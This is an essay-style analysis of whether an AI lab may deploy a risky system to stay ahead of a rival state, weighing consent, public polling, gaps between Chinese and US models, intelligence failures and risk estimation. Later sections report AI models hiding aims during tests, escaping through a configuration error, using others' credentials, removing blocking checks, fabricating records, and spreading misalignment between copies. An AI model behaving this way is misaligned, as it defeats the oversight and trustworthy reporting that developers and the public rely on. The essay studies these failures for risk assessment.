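Defenders of deployment can also point to nuclear deterrence. A large nuclear war could cause famine in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no part in the conflict. Those countries never agreed to the risk, so if deterrence is permissible, imposing a risk can't require consent from everyone it endangers.

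Many governments would reject the premise that nuclear deterrence is justified. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state took part. Deterrence also differs from deploying a dangerous AI system, because a government can keep its missiles unused for decades and the threat is supposed to prevent their use, whereas deployment puts the system to work immediately. Few supporters of deterrence would want a private company to own the missiles and decide when to launch them, so the comparison gives more support to a government imposing the risk than to a lab doing so.

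### What a state's approval can settle

A government's approval could give the lab a much stronger claim to impose the risk on that country's citizens. Elected governments already decide on war for all their citizens, including those who voted against them. If officials have the legal authority, have seen the lab's evidence and must answer to voters, the lab is acting more like a government contractor than a company risking the public's lives on its own. Approval means much less if one official gives it in secret after reading only the lab's own summary.

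A government's approval doesn't give the lab the same standing with foreigners, because they have no vote. If one state's approval were enough to justify imposing the risk on everyone, a Chinese lab with Beijing's permission could impose a 7% risk on Americans. An American might reply that a democracy's approval is worth more. That is a fair point about the rights of Americans, but Indonesians elected neither government, so neither government's approval gives a lab that standing with them.

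International law already covers part of this problem. After fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in Washington State, an arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another state. The ruling dealt with proven damage, so it's a weak precedent for a risk that may never materialize. Under the ruling, though, one government's permission isn't enough when the harm falls on people in another country.

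The government could claim self-defense, which sometimes justifies endangering bystanders. The usual rules of war still require that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the 7% case, the higher chance of extinction amounts to about 83 million extra expected deaths among outsiders. The outsiders would get some protection from the rival, but not enough to leave them better off. Approval from allied governments would cover more of the people at risk, and neutral governments could agree to a limit in advance. Neither would be easy if the evidence about the rival were secret.

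### Who sets the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that companies use claims of an AI arms race with China to decide whether AI's risks are acceptable, a decision that belongs to the public. They build on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the mathematical study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk but let people who can take account of public values decide whether to accept it. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts did both.

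Starr took the threat from rival states seriously, having supported the atomic bombing of Japan and worked through the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He still proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, based on the everyday risks that people normally accept. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with AI companies' promises that their models won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no number or clear definition of catastrophe. They also think rushing could weaken the country it is supposed to protect, because an enemy could tamper with the training data of military AI systems or exploit their other security flaws.

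There is some evidence that companies have left the public out of decisions about acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and another 0% for justifying departures from other industries' norms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says developers most often specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply, without stating what probability of harm is acceptable.

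Someone responsible for national security could accept much of this and still object that it doesn't help in an emergency. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that a society can take years or decades to agree on acceptable risks, and the rival may be only months away from a decisive capability. They also describe the arms race as "purported" and existential risk as "speculative", so they have little to say about what a democracy should do if both are real.

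The nuclear precedent is also less democratic than they suggest. Starr proposed his limit for power plants. The US government built the bomb in secret and tested it in July 1945 without asking the public. Physicists had concluded that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but, as Häggström points out, they wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. A democracy can therefore take such a risk without public debate, even after the original reason for taking it is gone.

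Secrecy and speed don't require leaving the limit to a company, though. Congress could set a maximum risk now and name the officials who would apply it to secret evidence later. It might choose a high limit for cases where a rival was about to win. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument therefore can't establish whether 7% is too much, but it is a good reason not to let the lab decide.

### How much risk the public would accept

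The most direct evidence is a survey of 933 Australians described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay for the same reduction. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

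These answers count strongly against running a 7% risk for profit or even major medical advances. They don't show what risk people would accept to stop a rival, because the benefits offered were a better climate and longer lives.

Americans seem more divided when the question involves China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll that month saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. The poll's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk.

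About eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). This suggests that many people would need strong evidence about the rival before they accepted a serious risk of losing control. But people rated the two goals separately, and someone who rates control as more important could still accept a small risk to it, so the poll doesn't show what percentage risk people would accept.

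Opinions may also change if the choice becomes more immediate. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Many of these voters have probably never had to weigh that danger against a Chinese victory, as they would in the kind of election Häggström has in mind.

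## Evidence that a rival is close to a decisive capability

In illustrative case A, a 14% chance of the rival getting there first is enough to justify a 5% risk of disaster. In case B, the lab needs 60%. An executive who says that China is about to win the AI race could mean either figure, or no figure at all. The statement also combines four claims that need separate evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a lab can usually see |
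|---|---|---|
| The rival has the capability or soon will | Results from the rival's best system, or proof that it has the chips, power and staff to build one | Released models, published research, attempts to copy or steal the lab's own models |
| The rival can put it to use | Trained operators, access to targets, orders from the leadership | Very little |
| The capability would be decisive | Exercises in which a comparable system beats the defenses that matter, including nuclear ones | What its own system can do to ordinary software |
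| The lab's deployment would prevent or offset it | A specific plan, tested against a stand-in for the rival's system | How its own system performs, but not the rival's networks or backups |

An intelligence service is much better placed than an AI lab to judge whether the rival can put a system to use, because it has satellite photographs, intercepted messages and sometimes a source inside the project. A lab usually understands the technology better. It may know from experience what a system can do with a given number of chips, while an analyst looking at a photograph of a data center may not know this.

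The first three claims together determine q, the chance that the rival gets there first if the lab waits. If a lab is 80% confident in each claim, given that the earlier ones are true, q is about 51%, which is too low for case B. At 50% confidence in each, q is 12.5%, which is too low even for case A. The fourth claim determines s, the chance that deploying prevents the rival's victory.

A rival's system could also cause a disaster without being decisive. In case A, that danger alone justifies a 5% risk, so the lab could drop the claim that the rival is close to a decisive capability. But the lab would then need evidence that the rival's system was unsafe, and even the rival's own engineers might not know whether it was.

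### When governments got it wrong

Governments have badly misjudged rivals' weapons programs in both directions, even with large intelligence services.

The fear of a German bomb, which drove the Manhattan Project, was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany still had excellent physicists, and it controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the advancing Allied armies to investigate German science, found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Its physicists hadn't even built a working reactor, which the Americans had done in December 1942.

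Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb. He left after learning near the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people, many of whom had other reasons to finish the work.

The "missile gap" was another overestimate. In August 1958, ten months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a US National Intelligence Estimate said that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capacity to field 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Later accounts say that only about four missiles were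 ready. The 1958 figure described what the Soviets could build if they chose to, and they had chosen to wait for a better missile. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. On September 20, 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most probably have one by mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviets had already tested one on August 29. The analysts had underestimated how much Soviet spies had helped, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American design.

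Western governments also missed the scale of Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Western officials suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they didn't learn how large the program was until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The program had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff.

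Four famous cases show how intelligence errors arose, but we can't use them to estimate how often intelligence is wrong, because people remember the failures. Analysts overestimated the threat from Germany and the Soviet Union when they judged them by what they had the resources to do. They underestimated how soon the Soviets would have a bomb when they assumed that the Soviets would have to develop it largely on their own. Someone assessing Chinese AI could make either mistake, by treating power plants and engineers as if they were a finished system, or by ignoring the possibility that China will steal one.

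Biopreparat also gives reason to doubt Katzke and Futerman's view that a superintelligence project would be too big to hide. A large AI data center would be harder to disguise than Biopreparat's factories, which could pass for vaccine plants, because it uses as much electricity as a city. But satellites can find the building more easily than they can reveal what its computers are doing.

### How far behind Chinese models are

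The best public evidence on the rival's capability comes from tests of released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Government testers have reached broadly similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI uses models' right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each model is, then compares the Chinese model with older American ones. On this scale, GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's strongest public model, would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would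 have a 50% chance of solving.

Two further studies looked at GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026 under its new name, Z.ai. They are CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Chinese model | Test | Comparable US model | Gap |
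|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
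| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The gap seems smaller in hacking than overall, which matters because a cyberattack is one of the more likely routes to a decisive capability. However, AISI considers its simulated attacks weaker evidence than its short tasks, because it has fewer of them.

The sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's May results suggested that it was growing, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and that a US agency may have a political agenda. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, although that comparison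 isn't specifically between China and the United States. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind, while CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found a gap of about eight months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models were only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark in the autumn, down from 15% earlier in the year. The best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. But a small difference in scores can represent a long delay, because if American models barely improve on a test over eight months, a Chinese model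 can be eight months behind and still get almost the same score.

The date of the comparison also matters, because a Chinese developer's lag is usually smallest on the day the developer releases a model and then grows until the next release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models.

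None of these measurements shows how close anyone is to a decisive capability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a better idea. Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test using 41 known flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in about 20 of the 41.

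The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Kimi K3 could therefore seriously endanger a small, badly protected business, but disabling another country's nuclear forces would be far harder.

### What public tests miss

All these results come from models that their developers released or let outsiders test. A Chinese project that was close to a decisive capability would have strong reasons to keep its system secret, so tests of DeepSeek and Kimi might look much the same whether or not the project existed. A state could also train a system specifically for hacking, which could be more dangerous than you would expect from its score on a general index.

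American labs have unreleased systems too, so the gap between the two countries' best secret systems could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't do everything it could to improve their performance. An army that spent months adapting a model to a particular target might get considerably better performance from it than AISI did.

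Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret project when its scientists drop out of public view. In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin about a possible atomic bomb. He had noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and correctly guessed that their work had become secret. AI researchers are well placed to notice if leading Chinese scientists stop publishing, skip conferences or leave their companies without saying where they are going. A lab may also detect more attempts to steal its models. Each of these signs has innocent or commercial explanations, so they are reasons to ask an intelligence service to investigate, but they can't justify deployment on their own.

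Evidence about China's aims is mixed. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. He also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense. His account of policymakers' goals makes a secret race to superintelligence less likely, but published plans would be a poor guide to a project the government wanted to hide. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons program, Biopreparat, for years while publicly supporting the ban on such weapons.

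### Why China seems closer than the tests suggest

Public impressions of Chinese AI often exceed its measured performance. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported excitement over GLM-5.2's apparent ability to match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. Two weeks later, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as level with a model from the previous December. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another computer language, GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.8 about 61%. But GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on two published sets of competition math problems, and a person who saw only those results could easily conclude that China had caught up.

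Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, thinks the deeper problem is psychological. She argues that many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and that anxiety about losing makes them notice evidence that China is winning. They may treat an official plan as already carried out, or a few impressive companies as typical of the whole industry. They also count resources that don't easily turn into better models.

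China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power can help a company run inefficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

China's supposed advantage in data is also smaller than it seems. Only about 1.1% of text on the web is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share the data their own platforms collect. Chinese and American developers therefore do most of their initial training on the same internet data. Later training increasingly relies on specialized data that surveillance records don't readily supply, such as worked solutions to difficult tasks. Qian cites an estimate that this later stage took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

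Several well-known researchers have gone back to China to run labs. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

Qian's argument is a good reason to distrust a general sense that China is catching up. It is much less useful against a specific report about a secret project, because people who are too anxious about a rival can still be right about a particular danger. Qian gives little weight to how widely each country uses AI because she is asking whether the United States can safely slow down at the frontier. Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power over decades should give adoption more weight.

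### Whether a lead would be decisive

People who expect a sudden decisive advantage usually think AI will speed up its own development. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) explains how this could produce such an advantage. A country whose AI systems do most of its AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, because each generation would help design the next. The country could use those systems to hold back other countries' projects while it built up its economy and invented weapons nobody else could match.

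Delaney's main counterargument is that the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government can keep the computers that control its missiles physically separate from outside networks, so hackers may have no way in. An attacker might send tiny drones to block the silos instead, but it would have to stop nearly every missile at once, before anyone noticed. If a few dozen warheads survived, the victim could destroy the attacker's largest cities, so the capability wouldn't be decisive.

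Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China expects it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is not the probability that a lead would actually be decisive, because Chinese leaders could overestimate or underestimate its effect.

Delaney also assumes that the United States is ahead. The argument for a runaway lead is weaker for a rival that is behind and has less computing power, because the leader would normally automate its research first and pull further away. The rival would have to overtake the leader while the leader held back, or steal the leader's system. Even with a stolen system, it might not have enough chips to run as many copies as the leader.

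The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect AI to affect military power more slowly. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they compare it to electricity, a general-purpose technology. They argue that such technologies have broad military effects, but only after a long delay, and that countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get half their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920. Owners had to redesign buildings and train workers before the new motors were much use. An army with excellent AI would similarly need new equipment, training and tactics, and its rivals could learn from it in the meantime.

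AI might spread much faster than electricity did, since it can do some of the redesigning and training itself. Cyberattacks also don't require a country to rebuild its factories, so a few hundred people with a very capable system could attack foreign networks within days of completing the system. Ding and Dafoe's argument is therefore most reassuring about conquest through economic and military growth, which would take years and be hard to hide. Delaney's point about nuclear retaliation is more useful against a sudden cyberattack.

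America's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 shows how hard it can be to turn a technical lead into domination. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and its leaders didn't want another war, so a more ruthless government with a more flexible technology might gain more from its lead. Still, a lab that says a six-month lead would be decisive should explain why that lead would achieve more than four years of nuclear monopoly did.

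### Whether deploying would stop the rival

The American bomb didn't prevent the Soviet one. Stalin already had a small atomic program, and two weeks after Hiroshima he put it under a powerful new committee with almost unlimited resources. The American success had shown that a bomb was possible, and spies had supplied a design. American weapons later helped deter Soviet attacks, so a lab could argue that its system would offset the rival's capability without preventing it. That argument requires a different plan, because deterrence works only if the lab's country can survive the first attack.

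Releasing an AI system publicly could also help the rival by giving it a better model to copy through distillation. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. Using the system only inside the lab would reduce this problem, but the lab would then have to explain how internal use would protect anyone else.

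A lab can collect some useful evidence itself. If it expects the rival to match its current public model in seven months, it could have that model attack a replica of a hospital network or power company, first with ordinary defenses and then with defenses prepared by the new system. If the new defenses helped little, the lab would have no reason to expect the new system to stop the rival's real attacks. Even if they helped a lot, the lab would still need to know how many real hospitals and power companies could install them in time.

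A plan to disable the rival's project is much harder for a lab to test. The lab would have to know where the rival keeps its backups, which of its computers aren't connected to the internet and how quickly it could rebuild.

### Updating on a secret report

Suppose a lab initially sees a 10% chance that the rival will reach a decisive capability first if the lab waits. An official then shows the lab's chief executive an intelligence report that the rival is close. Suppose also that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the rival is close as if it is not.

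The odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. This is above the 14% threshold in case A, so the lab should now deploy, but below the 60% threshold in case B, so there it should still wait. To raise the probability to 60% from the same starting odds, the report would have to be 13.5 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

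The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A lab that began at 2% would reach only about 7.5% after reading the same report, too low for either case. One that began at 30% would reach about 63%, high enough for both. Two executives could therefore agree on how reliable the report was and still disagree about whether to deploy. They would need to re-examine the evidence on chips, models and nuclear defenses to find out why their starting probabilities differed so much.

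The factor of four is also easy to overestimate. It might mean a 40% chance of seeing such a report if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. But if officials are under pressure to find evidence of a Chinese breakthrough, alarming reports will also appear when there hasn't been one. If the chance of a false alarm rises to 30%, the report raises the lab's estimate only from 10% to about 13%, just short of case A's threshold. The Air Force's missile estimates show why the lab should also check whether a report's source benefits from raising alarm.

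A second report with the same reliability would raise the estimate from 31% to 64%, but only if it were independent of the first. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials claimed that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories. They relied almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose false story appeared in about a hundred separate intelligence reports. If both reports about the rival's AI come from the same source, the estimate should stay near 31%.

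A search that finds nothing is also evidence, and it is stronger when the search was more likely to detect a real project. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret project exists, and investigators find no sign of one. If the search had a 70% chance of detecting a real project and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the lab's estimate should fall to about 3%. If the chance of detection was only 20%, with the same false alarm rate, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. Western governments were in something like the second situation with Biopreparat for years, until Pasechnik defected.

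## Evidence for the size of the lab's own risk

A lab also needs a well-supported estimate of the chance that its own system will cause a disaster, because the decision to deploy depends on it. In the illustrative cases, the break-even risk is about 15% in case A and about 4% in case B. If the lab puts its own risk at 1%, it should deploy in both cases. At 7%, it should deploy in case A and wait in case B. At 30%, it should wait in both.

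OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the evidence used in the company's risk assessments, including model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. One way to turn such evidence into a percentage is to break a disaster into stages and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier stages have happened. The table shows this method, with invented inputs, for a system that has passed its tests but might be working against its makers.

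| Chance that | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has dangerous aims that the tests missed | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| It gets past the safeguards and acts on them | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| The result is irreversible and global | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| **Chance of disaster** | **1%** | **7%** | **30%** |

The highest result is thirty times the lowest, although no single estimate differs by more than a factor of five. (Misuse by people is a separate route to disaster and would need its own estimates.)

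Much of the disagreement in the first row can come from how far people trust the tests. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its system has dangerous aims, and then an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit would catch such aims five times out of six, the chance falls to 10%, but if it would catch them only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 35%. With the other middle estimates unchanged, the risk of disaster is 2% in the first case and 7% in the second.

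A lab can measure how good its audits are by training copies of the system to have hidden aims and counting how often the auditors find them. But a planted aim could be easier to find than one that developed on its own in a more capable system.

### What tests and incidents can show

When a system fails capability tests, the results put a fairly firm upper limit on the risk. A model that can't break into a defended network or carry out a plan over several days, even with expert help, has few ways to take control of anything, whatever its aims.

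A lab racing a rival state can't rely much on the argument that its system is too weak to cause a disaster. It wants to deploy the system because it is powerful enough to stop the rival, and a system that powerful could probably cause a disaster too. If the system fails tests of specific capabilities, that could still rule out particular routes to disaster, such as designing a pathogen.

Behavioral tests are poor at ruling out rare events. If a system behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, the lab can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar situations. A system that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 300 times daily. To show by testing alone, with the same confidence, that serious misbehavior happens less than once in ten million tasks, the lab would need about 30 million tests without serious misbehavior.

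These figures also assume that the system behaves the same way in deployment as in tests, but a model may change its behavior when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, warns that this could make misbehavior look either rarer or more common than it is. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But a lab deciding whether to deploy needs to know how dangerous one model is. A system that was hiding its aims would probably look safer in tests than it was.

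OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which keep changing the tests in search of misbehavior. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records without telling the user. These findings prove that such failures can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often, because the auditors look for the worst cases.

Incidents can show that a lab's risk estimate is wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had another escape on September 20, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. If a lab's safety argument had predicted one escape every ten years, the chance of two or more in one year would be about 1 in 200,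 so the lab should suspect that the argument was wrong.

Estimating the chance of a disaster from minor incidents is much harder. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Even if that count is right, nobody knows how many incidents the monitors missed, or how many minor failures to expect for every irreversible one.

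### How a system can change during deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When it deploys them internally, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. When it deploys them externally, it also protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

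IT之家 adds that OpenAI is introducing safety cases throughout training, which will slow releases, and that it can cut off a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and give the order. The risk also rises during internal use, because employees can give models access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages.

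*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that tests before deployment can miss a danger that arises later. An AI system might start with good aims and acquire bad ones while working on an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the bad aims to other copies of itself through shared code, memory files or altered instructions. Redwood cites a milder case in which xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a time.

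Tests might miss this change. If one task in a million triggers it, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of triggering it even once. Ten million tasks in deployment would trigger it about ten times, and a single affected copy might be enough if its aims could spread.

Redwood Research compared what five developers had published about their models. Only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed the danger of misalignment spreading, and its later summaries of the overall risk left this out. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but didn't mention misalignment spreading. The system cards (documents describing a model and its test results) for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control, though OpenAI's included more of the relevant evidence.

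Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos isn't careful or strategic enough to spread bad aims without someone noticing. Redwood Research largely agrees and thinks the danger is still quite unlikely with current systems. But Redwood expects this argument to stop being valid soon, and the argument probably wouldn't apply to a system that could outwit a rival state.

### Safety cases and expert judgment

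A safety case combines the evidence into an argument that other people can check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

In November, OpenAI chose four outside groups to assess its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

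- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests don't bring out attempts at subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

These claims depend on one another. If the last is false, a model could hide its intentions during tests and internal use, so the evidence for the second and third would be much weaker. A lab that multiplied the four probabilities as though they were independent could get a badly misleading estimate.

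The assessors may also miss things that employees know. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessor groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and that they could ask to speak to more people.

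Someone has to use judgment to turn even the best safety case into a percentage. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that this is normal in risk management. Experts' estimates are often imprecise and contested, but when doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have nothing better to use.

How a lab combines its experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates. If three experts give 1%, 7% and 30%, the ordinary average is about 13%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together) is about 6%. A lab that considers each expert equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, because the chance of disaster is then the sum of one-third of each figure. Whichever method it uses, the lab should publish the range, because three experts who all said 13% would produce the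 same average.

### The calculation behind the Trinity test

Edward Teller raised the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more energy and heat more air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast such reactions would add energy with how fast radiation would carry it away. They did the calculations before the Trinity test in July 1945 and summarized them in a 1946 report, LA-602, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

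Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists assumed the worst case, that every collision would cause a reaction. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures far beyond what the bombs then under consideration could produce. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown the disaster to be "incredibly impossible". Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a transcript of the interview.

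LA-602 didn't give a probability, and it expressed less confidence than Bethe did. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through radioactive contamination and the shock to the earth.

A figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. LA-602 contains no such figure, so Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have used the number to mean "practically zero".

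Compton did compare the danger with defeat, and later wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But a limit of three in a million makes little sense as a break-even risk. If Germany had been certain to win without the bomb, and certain not to win with it, that limit would imply that a German victory was only about as bad as 7,000 deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

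LA-602 got an upper limit on risk by exaggerating one known process. An AI lab can't do the same, because even very pessimistic assumptions about the known ways its system might cause a disaster would leave out the unknown ones.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

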